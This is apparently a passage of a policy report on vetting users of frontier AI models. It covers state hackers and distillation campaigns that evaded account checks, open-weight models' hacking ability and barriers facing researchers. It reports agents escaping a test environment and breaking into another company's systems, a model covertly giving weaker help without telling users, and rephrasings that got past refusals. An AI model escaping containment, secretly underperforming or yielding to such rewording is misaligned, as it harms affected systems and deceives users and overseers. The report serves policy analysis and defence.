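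China was already an unsupported region, but the country rule didn't keep the group out. Anthropic did not disclose how the group got its accounts or where it connected from. A nationality or ID check might have slowed the group down, but a state agency can supply a credible applicant with a convincing passport more easily than almost anyone else.

The case also shows a risk of purpose checks that rely on the user's word, since the operators had a good cover story. They would have found it harder to produce evidence from third parties, such as a contract with each of the 30 organisations they were supposedly testing. Anthropic's current programme for professional testers asks for some evidence of this kind, but a state-backed security company could probably supply it.

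Monitoring detected the group only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. At its peak, the group sent several requests per second, which no human tester could do by hand. A more patient group might have stayed below whatever level triggered detection.

Later cases show that an account holder's identity can reveal little about who is using the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, apparently affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole AI access keys while breaking into companies. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even thorough checks on the key's owner could not have prevented this, because the owner was a genuine customer.

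### Distillation through thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer), 13 million of them by MiniMax. In response, it tightened verification for some types of account. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave figures for five of them.

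| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

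These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Distillation continued despite tighter verification, but the increase doesn't prove that the verification failed, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation and the two reports cover different periods. Other American companies have the same problem. OpenAI has been drawing attention to distillation since early 2025, and Google published its own account in 2026.

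Country checks did little to stop these campaigns. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, both supported countries. The laboratories usually bought access from proxy services, which open accounts under false identities or use stolen keys and payment cards. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept answers for training, so some people used Claude without knowing it. One customer, whom Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person with what they thought was Moonshot's model. Another was working with data from a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry. Asking about nationality would not have helped, because Anthropic had no contact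 with these customers.

The most encouraging evidence for vetting is that Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, the models with the tightest access, which only approved organisations could use. The laboratories may have seen no way to get access, or they may already have got what they needed from the public models.

Strong safeguards can also work without vetting. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, which was open to the public but had strict cyber safeguards. It gave up and used an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. Zhipu could still get similar material from those models. Likewise, if only one provider tightens its checks, the users it blocks may turn to other providers.

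### Subsidiaries and shell companies

Anthropic's ownership rule is aimed at a more open form of access, in which companies from restricted regions use Claude through their foreign subsidiaries. The rule probably works well against businesses with real names and published accounts. A carmaker's European subsidiary is unlikely to invent a false owner to get access to Claude, and it couldn't easily build a product on Claude without anyone noticing. The rule is much less effective against a company that hides its owner. MiniMax, for example, ran a proxy service through a shell company that had no obvious link to it, and the service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic thinks MiniMax set up the service to collect customers' exchanges with those models as training data.

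A rule like this therefore tends to exclude the subsidiaries that tell the truth. It still helps stop Chinese groups from openly building their businesses on Claude, but it does less to stop espionage or distillation.

### What open-weight models change

Someone whom a provider refuses can download an open-weight model instead. How much the refusal achieves depends on how good that model is.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that by mid-2026 the best open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

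In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests, one of which used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% on this test, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2. But it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target, which the most capable models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

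The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary user would have got less help from them, so the real difference for an attacker was smaller than the scores suggest. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made the attack easier than a real one.

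The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak scores. A model trained on another model's answers could well learn less of a skill that safeguards mostly keep out of those answers. If so, strong safeguards on closed models also limit what open-weight models can do, at least for a while.

These results were soon out of date. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3. In an experiment by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model used about $1,000 of computing power to build a working attack on the Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The attack could read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords as soon as the visitor loaded a web page. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found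 that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but AISI and CAISI had reported much the same about Kimi K3.

Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with better security, and that neither completed the hardest one. Kimi refused none of the tasks. A successful attack cost about $42 to run (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The US government had barred every foreigner from Mythos 5 in June, five months before anyone in the world could download a model about as good at these tasks.

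For hacking, refusing someone a closed model mostly delays them by some months. In the invented example, the country check cost $3.3 million per attacker stopped. If nine in ten of those attackers switch to an open-weight model that serves them equally well, the cost per attack prevented rises to about $33 million. But innocent users can switch too, so they lose less than the $200 assumed in the example. As open-weight models improve, refusals prevent fewer attacks and do less harm to innocent users.

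Most attackers who switch to Kimi K3 would have to rent powerful machines or pay a company that hosts the model, because its 2.8 trillion parameters are far too many for a home computer. The hosting company could keep records and run its own checks. These results are also only about hacking. AISI warns that they can't be extended to other abilities, so a refusal might still prevent more misuse in biology.

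### The case for checking anyway

Supporters of vetting can accept all of this and still argue that checks are worth having if they make misuse harder or more expensive, even if people can evade them.

This argument is strongest for distillation. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 860 per account. If every account had needed a different person's ID and live selfie, Alibaba would have had to find 3,500 people, and then replacements whenever Anthropic banned some of them. At a hypothetical $100 each, the first 3,500 would cost $350,000, which Alibaba could easily afford. But recruiting thousands of people is slow and conspicuous, and any of them might reveal the operation. If Alibaba used fewer accounts instead, each would have to send more requests, which would make it easier to detect.

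Anthropic can now require ID when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Looking for these signs first is sensible because the company then asks for documents mostly from people it already has some reason to suspect. In the invented example, it could look for the 100 without checking the ID of most of the 10 million users.

Being able to trace misuse is a good reason to keep records, though not necessarily to collect passports. Anthropic used data attached to requests to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also used internet addresses and information from other companies. A verified ID would help more with a careless lone attacker who used their own name, but it could lead investigators to the wrong person if an attacker used a borrowed passport.

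Deterrence is plausible but very hard to observe, because people who decide not to sign up leave no evidence. The threat of being identified should matter most to criminals who live where the police might arrest them, and least to foreign intelligence officers, whose own governments assign them the work.

The delay may be the most valuable benefit. Before comparable models were widely available, Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But finding a flaw only helps if someone fixes it and users install the fix. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from repairs that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published but not yet sent to users. Defenders who are slow to distribute fixes can therefore help attackers.

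Defenders can also protect themselves in ways that don't depend on vetting users. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Fixing these makes an organisation safer from every attacker, including those who passed the ID check.

### What providers would have to publish

A count of banned accounts isn't enough to judge whether a check works. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A lower number the next year could mean that the checks kept more attackers out, or that Anthropic missed more of them. A higher number could mean that attackers got better at passing the checks, or that Anthropic got better at detecting them.

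To show the effect of a check, a provider would need to publish at least:

- how many people it asked to verify, and how many passed, failed or gave up, for each type of check and each country
- how many confirmed attackers had already passed that check, and how many had used a reseller or a stolen key instead
- how many legitimate users it refused by mistake, which it could estimate by reviewing a random sample of refusals
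- how long attackers had access before it caught them, and how many came back after a ban

Even with these figures, a provider would not know what would have happened without the check. It could find out by introducing an ID check for a randomly chosen half of new accounts and comparing confirmed misuse in the two halves a few months later. Attackers are so rare that the trial would need a lot of accounts. At the rate in the invented example, one in 100,000, a million accounts would include about ten attackers, too few to learn much from. Resale and distillation accounts are much more common, so a trial could measure the effect on them sooner.

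To measure how well its checks prevent rare and serious attacks, the provider could hire outside testers to try to get past them, then publish how many succeeded, how long they took and what they spent. The provider would know exactly how many people tried, which it never knows with real attackers.

Black-market prices for access are another measure, one that doesn't rely on the provider's own detection. If a new check makes accounts harder to get, resellers should have to charge more, and researchers could compare prices before and after the check begins. If prices stay the same, that would suggest the check mostly inconveniences honest users. A rise would be weaker evidence that the check works, since resellers also charge more when a model becomes more popular. Providers would also have to compare results with each other, because a fall in misuse at one company is no gain if the same people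 have moved to another.

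## Unequal access among researchers

Providers don't publish how many legitimate users they refuse by mistake, but their rules show which researchers are most at risk of this. Nationality is only one of several things that can count against someone.

### Seven obstacles to access

| Obstacle | Where it has applied | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passport | The June 2026 order. Some Claude users also blame their passports for closed accounts | Almost nothing |
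| Unsupported country | The country lists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Move abroad |
| Excluded or listed employer | Anthropic's ban on organisations based in, or controlled from, unsupported regions. US export lists could have a similar effect if the law treated access to a model as an export | Change jobs |
| No institution | OpenAI's biology programmes and Anthropic's Red Team Access | Find an organisation that will apply |
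| No business contract | GPT-Rosalind, for most laboratories outside the United States | Persuade the employer to buy one |
| Unrecognised credentials | The testing certificates that Anthropic asks small security firms for | Earn one that Anthropic accepts |
| Restricted topic | Virology, molecular design and some AI research on Anthropic's Fable models | Apply for verification, if the field has a programme |

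Topic restrictions can limit the help available to people who would pass every other check. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

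The hidden limit infuriated researchers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that it would hold back people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic apologised within a day and made the limit visible, but kept it. Making it visible was an improvement, because a scientist who doesn't know about a limit may record a weakened answer as the best the model can do.

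### Three researchers under the current rules

An Iranian doctoral student in Zurich uses AI to design enzymes. She can have ordinary accounts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because Switzerland is a supported country, her university is Swiss, and the companies' written rules don't mention her citizenship. If OpenAI asks for ID, it should accept her Swiss residence permit. She may be more nervous about showing Anthropic an Iranian passport, given what Russian and Chinese citizens have reported. She can't use her accounts while she visits her parents in Tehran.

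For more specialised access, being a student causes her more trouble than being Iranian. OpenAI offers free ChatGPT accounts to research faculty and postdocs, so she can't apply, but an approved supervisor can give her one of two places for collaborators. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's biology model, is harder to get. The academic plan that OpenAI describes is only for laboratories at US universities, so her university would have to apply and would need an Enterprise or Business agreement.

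If OpenAI approved the university, the university would decide which staff could use the model. OpenAI expects applicants to have controls against misuse by insiders, and a cautious security officer might deny an Iranian researcher access even though OpenAI never asked about nationality. While the June order was in force, the law treated both her and her Swiss supervisor as foreign persons.

A virologist at a public laboratory in Nigeria studies how mpox spreads. Nigeria is a supported country, and the form for OpenAI's general biology programme contains no nationality test. But her laboratory has to apply, and someone with authority must sign the application. OpenAI also expects formal controls against insider threats and misconduct. A large American university has offices that handle this, but a small public laboratory may have to create the controls itself, however careful its scientists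 are.

Her best route is probably OpenAI's biodefence programme. OpenAI says it welcomes government-affiliated teams and will favour applicants with a clear plan for sharing their results, which should suit a public laboratory. If OpenAI turns her down, she can submit a revised proposal. She may not qualify for free ChatGPT for academics, because a government laboratory might not count as an academic institution.

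Anthropic is harder for her to approach. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, described Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program this autumn as invite-only. If that is still true, her chances depend less on the quality of her application than on whether anyone at Anthropic has heard of her laboratory.

The third researcher is an American in Ohio who works on her own, finding software flaws and living on the rewards companies pay for reporting them. She meets the nationality and residence requirements, and can apply as an individual for Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue.

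She can't go much further on her own, because both companies reserve their stronger cyber tiers almost entirely for organisations. A penetration testing firm in Stockholm can apply for tools that she can't. Much of the funding is also for groups. OpenAI set aside $10 million in API credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws, and Anthropic has a $35 million fund for organisations that help secure open-source software. She could register a company, but it might be too new to qualify for Red Team Access at first.

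### Whom the programmes have admitted

The best public figures are for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says roughly 50 partners had access from April, and about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, would join from June. Business Today (2026) repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All except India are rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

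Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. If that is the standard, hardly any university laboratory could meet it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Such lobbying would also have favoured well-connected applicants.

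Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means at least 200,000, Glasswing had admitted at most one in a thousand of them by June.

| Programme | Published number | Published breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations by June 2026 | Some countries and industries |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak | A plan for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | Examples of organisations |
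| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | A plan for 10,000 people at first, then 100,000 | Examples of institutions |
| Anthropic's places for scientists | 10,000 free or discounted places | None known |
| GPT-Rosalind | None known | Examples of organisations |
| Anthropic's cyber and life sciences verification | None known | None known |

There is no public count of the researchers that any of these programmes has refused, or of applicants by nationality, and there seems to be no survey of refused researchers. We therefore can't tell whether a Nigerian laboratory is less likely to apply than an equally good one in Belgium, or less likely to be accepted when it does.

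The order in which countries get access is easier to see. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind to American organisations about five months before offering it to anyone else. It also started with American organisations when it offered Daybreak to hospitals, local governments and others with small security budgets, and said partner countries would follow. ChatGPT for Academic Researchers is an exception, because the first institutions OpenAI named were the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris.

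### What the June order did to researchers

Nationality made no difference to researchers outside Anthropic for the first two weeks, because Americans had lost both models too. The order probably divided colleagues by citizenship only at Anthropic, which had to bar its foreign employees but had no legal reason to bar its American ones. The foreign employees were without Mythos 5 for 14 days, until the second letter restored their access.

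We don't know how many people this was. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, and says no public figures exist for individual companies. The share whom the order could bar must be smaller, because the 70% includes naturalised citizens, green card holders and Americans who studied overseas, none of whom count as foreign persons.

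The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China, according to Fortune (2026). No published data show that they did. The order may still have frightened people, especially since officials had reportedly considered barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models before the industry talked them out of it.

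University groups probably lost little. They could still use Anthropic's older models, and few can have built a project around Fable 5, which had been public for only three days. Nobody appears to have counted the interrupted studies.

The order could have done more damage to safety testing. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the order classed its British staff as foreign persons. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. It also notes that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access within days. Neither Anthropic nor the institute appears to have said publicly how much testing the order delayed.

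### What older vetting schemes suggest

Governments were vetting researchers long before they worried about chatbots, and three older cases give some idea of what to expect.

The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme screens students by both nationality and subject. Since 2007, many foreign postgraduates in fields with military uses, such as aerospace engineering, have needed a Foreign Office certificate before they can begin. Citizens of the EU, Switzerland, the United States, Japan and a few other countries are exempt. If the Iranian student moved her enzyme project to Britain, she might need a certificate that a Swiss classmate with the same project would not.

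The Guardian reported in 2023 that the Foreign Office had refused 13 people in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022. The rise must partly reflect changes in government policy. The government had extended the scheme to advanced conventional weapons technology in 2020 and to researchers, as well as students, in 2021. It had also become much more suspicious of scientific links with China. A narrow check on AI users could also grow quickly once officials have a system for running it.

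The comparison fits best if a provider asks only some nationalities for extra proof before answering questions on sensitive subjects. The consequences are less alike, because someone refused a certificate can lose a doctorate or a job, while a refused AI user may find another model. The figures also don't show how many of the 1,104 would have done any harm.

In April 2025, the US National Institutes of Health introduced a different test, based on the location of a researcher's institution. It barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access data, which includes genetic and health records of Americans. The ban applied to an American at Peking University but not to a Chinese geneticist at Stanford. The agency announced it on 2 April and applied it two days later.

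This is very close to Anthropic's rule on organisations, and it shows that a government can restrict sensitive material by institution without sorting individuals by nationality. Two differences weaken the comparison. A researcher can keep a downloaded dataset, whereas a provider can cut off access to a model at any time, so there is less reason to refuse a doubtful user at the outset. A chatbot is also much easier to replace than the medical records of a particular group of patients. There seems to be no published count of the projects that the ban ended.

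The third case is the China Initiative, under which the US Justice Department investigated suspected economic espionage from 2018 to 2022 and prosecuted several academics for failing to disclose links with China. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities as the programme was ending. It found that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had won federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them.

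Scientists who felt strongly about the subject may have been more likely to respond. An earlier survey, by the Committee of 100 (an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans) and the University of Arizona, gives stronger evidence of fear because it included a comparison group. In 2021, about 51% of scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with 12% of other scientists.

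Stanford researchers found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent who actually left the United States rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021. The pandemic and better jobs in China must explain some of the increase.

AI vetting should frighten researchers far less than the threat of prison, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many would leave over a closed account. The surveys are more useful as evidence of who is affected. The Justice Department said it was concerned with conduct, not ancestry, yet many American citizens felt like suspects. If AI providers close accounts without explanation after users show a Chinese passport, they could easily have the same effect on a smaller scale.

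### RUSI's case against security-driven gatekeeping

In June 2026, the think tank RUSI argued that the United States was "securitising" access to frontier models. In security studies, this means treating an issue as such an urgent threat that a small group can decide on it outside ordinary politics. RUSI accepts that some models deserve security attention and that tiered access can be reasonable, but it objects that a few people are deciding who gets access using criteria that outsiders can't see. It predicts that this will lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

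Access is fragmented because every company and government invents its own tiers. The American researcher in Ohio has to prove herself separately to OpenAI and Anthropic because neither accepts the other's approval. RUSI reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access a company has given them. It contrasts the US executive order, which relies on a classified threshold, with the EU's AI Act, which publicly states when the EU's AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model. But the EU's code of practice doesn't define the "appropriate access" that companies are asked to give outside evaluators.

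RUSI uses "exclusion" mainly to mean that countries outside the United States get left behind. The June order and the second letter, which at first restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations, both support this. But in *The Anthropic episode*, a reply to European politicians who called the order a "kill switch", the law professor Christakis makes a good case that it wasn't aimed at allies. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. It then turned to export law, which can restrict only foreigners, so the order had to be limited to them.

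If Christakis is right, exclusion was a side effect of the law available to officials. Christakis also calls nationality a poor proxy for dangerous use, because the order applied to a French engineer who protects a hospital but not to an American cybercriminal.

The exclusion has also become less severe since RUSI wrote about it, because Fable 5 and GPT-Rosalind are now both available outside the United States. The richest institutions in allied countries have benefited most, so the gap between laboratories in Munich and Lagos may be harder to close than the gap between those in Munich and Boston.

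RUSI's most serious concern is capture. Without a shared standard, each company negotiates with the US government alone, and a company that depends on government contracts, or is already in a dispute with officials, can't easily refuse. Companies also benefit financially from being trusted government partners. Two later events fit this prediction. Officials approved individual customers for GPT-5.6 in late June, and the US government now helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest cyber tier. But "capture" may be too strong, since Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court in the autumn.

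RUSI runs a taskforce that develops standards for secure access, so it has a stake in this argument, but its account of the problem fits the public record well.

### How vetting can widen access

Supporters of tiers reply that the alternative to vetting is often a blanket rule that denies access to all researchers equally. Wybitul argues that where a model already refuses to answer, offering verification can only help.

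The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) gives a first-hand account of an individual getting past a refusal within a day. Claude blocked its writer's security research one morning, and the writer applied to Anthropic's verification programme and got approval the same afternoon. This one case doesn't tell us how most applicants fare, and people who wait for months may be less inclined to write about their experience.

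Providers can also share the results of a restricted model without sharing the model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask Mythos to write an attack, so knowing who they are matters much less. Biologists could benefit from a similar tool, such as one that checks a vaccine design and returns only a safety report.

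However, Wybitul's argument rests on a weak assumption, that the provider would have refused the question anyway. Once a provider has a tier for verified virologists, it may refuse more virology questions from everyone else, on the grounds that those with a good reason can apply. The Nigerian virologist would then be worse off if she couldn't get into the tier. Wybitul acknowledges that some certificates aren't available everywhere and suggests that staff could review applicants who can't get them by hand in the meantime. A provider would need to pay for enough reviewers, including some who know what a Nigerian biosafety qualification involves.

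Better filters can improve access without vetting users. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic's rewritten biology filter cut the number of biology requests that Fable passed to a weaker model by roughly 85% in August. That improvement reached every Fable user, including students and people without an institution. Most questions from professional virologists are probably among the 15% of those requests still passed to the weaker model, so these researchers still need some form of verification.

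### Lost defensive work

Excluding researchers can also hurt people who have never heard of these models. CyberScoop reports that Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an older Anthropic model. An organisation that can't use such a model will probably find fewer flaws, and attackers may find the ones it misses.

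It is tempting to calculate what the June shutdown cost. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly eight weeks. At that rate, an 18-day interruption would delay the discovery of about 3,200 more:

10,000 ÷ 56 days × 18 days ≈ 3,200

The real loss was probably much smaller. The order didn't name Mythos Preview, so partners may have been able to go back to it. Anthropic also says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. If a company already has hundreds of unfixed flaws, a two-week delay in finding more makes little difference.

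The security expert Katie Moussouris was more critical. After Anthropic showed her the research that had prompted the order, she concluded that the export controls "harm US cybersecurity", because defenders have to find, fix and test flaws every day. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security problems, but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". Moussouris's description of defensive work is hard to dispute, though she wasn't a neutral reviewer, since Anthropic chose to consult her.

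### Fewer outside checks on models

Outside researchers find problems that a company might miss or prefer not to publish, but they often have poor access even when nobody asks about their nationality. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

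The same paper tests how much access an auditor needs. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to do three auditing tasks. They varied each network's computing capacity, the number of queries it could send to the audited model, and how much of that model it could access, from final answers to internal calculations.

In the first task, which measured whether a model treated two groups differently, more questions and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model's internals. In the second, the auditor had to detect a developer who cheated by reporting the model's response to a different question, and access to the internal calculations was decisive. The third task was to detect lies by large language models. Some internal access mattered there too, but more wasn't always better. The first two experiments used small models the researchers had built themselves, so the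 results may not apply to a system like Fable.

The effect of excluding researchers depends on the kind of audit. A researcher in Nairobi with an ordinary paid account could check a chatbot for discrimination quite well, provided she could afford enough questions. Country and nationality rules threaten this work because she could lose her account under them. Detecting a dishonest developer requires access that companies give to very few outsiders of any nationality, so opening ordinary accounts to everyone wouldn't be enough.

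### A turn to Chinese open-weight models

RUSI also warns that restrictions will push other countries towards models that nobody can switch off. It points out that Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, that Singapore's national AI programme was building on Qwen, and that Huawei was marketing DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

These examples don't show that gatekeeping caused the change. RUSI was writing within weeks of the June order, so Singapore had chosen Qwen before the order. Open-weight models are also cheap, and users can adapt them to local languages and run them on their own machines, which would be good reasons to choose them even if Anthropic and OpenAI served everybody. Nobody has published figures that separate users who left because of access rules from those who left for other reasons.

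Restrictions give people one more reason to switch models, and that reason becomes stronger as the alternatives improve. The researcher in Ohio can't get Red Team Access, but she can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, or rent it from a hosting company. It is unlikely to refuse her questions, which helps her work. But Anthropic, which could have verified her identity and watched for misuse, learns nothing about what she or anyone else does with the model.

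Open-weight models might not be as good a substitute for the virologist in Nigeria, because it isn't clear how good they are at virology. If they are still much worse than OpenAI's models, she loses more from being excluded than the security researcher does. If they become as good, she will have less need of OpenAI's approval, and so will anyone who wants to make a virus more dangerous.

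## Proposals for vetting individuals without excluding whole countries

A provider that refuses a whole country doesn't have to vet the people in it. Most alternatives either give the provider more information about a particular researcher or limit what that researcher can do. Several use methods from DNA manufacturers and statistics offices, which have vetted researchers for years.

### Stricter checks for riskier capabilities

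A provider will refuse fewer people by mistake if it vets only those who seek access to something dangerous. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out such a scheme, designed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. It covers specialised tools, such as those that design proteins, rather than general chatbots. The developer rates each tool by how much it could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The checks depend on this rating and on whether users download the model or use it through an API.

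| Risk level and example | Checks before a download | Checks before API use |
|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts whether proteins interact | None | None |
| 2: models many kinds of protein or genome, without laboratory validation | Email or phone, and an affiliation | None |
| 3: designs gene therapy viruses that evade immunity | Also an ID or a call, and signs of scientific work | Email or phone, and an affiliation |
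| 4: learned from dangerous pathogens and validated in the laboratory | Also project documents, such as a grant | Also an ID or a call, and signs of scientific work |

API users face lighter checks because the developer can watch what they do and cut off their access. Google DeepMind already makes a similar distinction with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it online, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

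None of these checks uses the person's nationality. The virologist in Nigeria could point to her publications and speak to the developer by video. But Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions. One of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to weigh the evidence, and the developer has to pay for that person. A university team with high staff turnover could struggle to keep up even the basic email and affiliation check, so Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms that would vet users for many developers.

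Some material may be too dangerous to share even with vetted users. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse harmful biology questions, recommends that developers remove one category of content from the training data and refuse it to everyone except researchers who check that the removal worked. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could access a second category, and the rest would be open to all.

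Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose tiers for every AI system:

- AI for Learning is deliberately limited in capability, and anyone can use it anonymously.
- AI for Exploration is for research and development. Users register, and the checks tighten as the model becomes more capable.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI is only for vetted organisations and purposes, with identity checks and full records of use.

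A system gets a rating from 1 to 3 on each of four criteria: its capability, its autonomy, the harm it could do in its field, and its intended use and proven safety. The highest rating decides the tier. A frontier model sold as a teaching aid might score 3 for capability, 2 for autonomy, 1 for its field and 1 for intended use, which puts it in the top tier. Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes to run the scheme and an international standards body to publish the criteria.

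Toh and Jain's scheme has no nationality test, but it could exclude far more people than today's rules do. Taken literally, it would close frontier models that the public can now use, such as Fable 5, to anyone outside a vetted organisation. It classifies whole systems, so it can't let a dentist use a frontier model to tidy up invoices but block her questions about viruses. Wybitul's design can, because it classifies individual answers. Toh and Jain accept that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands and that some developers would publish their models' weights anyway. They don't estimate the scheme's cost.

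Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, deal with a smaller group, the outside evaluators who test closed models. Their matrix, which they developed at RUSI, rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. These are a few of its ratings:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Tampering with the model |
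|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High |

A developer could use the matrix to match its precautions to the task. Someone who checks a chatbot for discrimination mostly needs to ask it questions, so the developer doesn't have to take the same precautions as it would with someone who could steal the model's weights. Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts for the ratings, which they call indicative. Google supported the project.

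A developer has less reason to ask about citizenship if it rates the access rather than the person. But one of the suggested controls, tiering evaluators by "clearance", could still lead developers to ask, because governments mostly reserve security clearances for their own citizens.

### How DNA companies vet their customers

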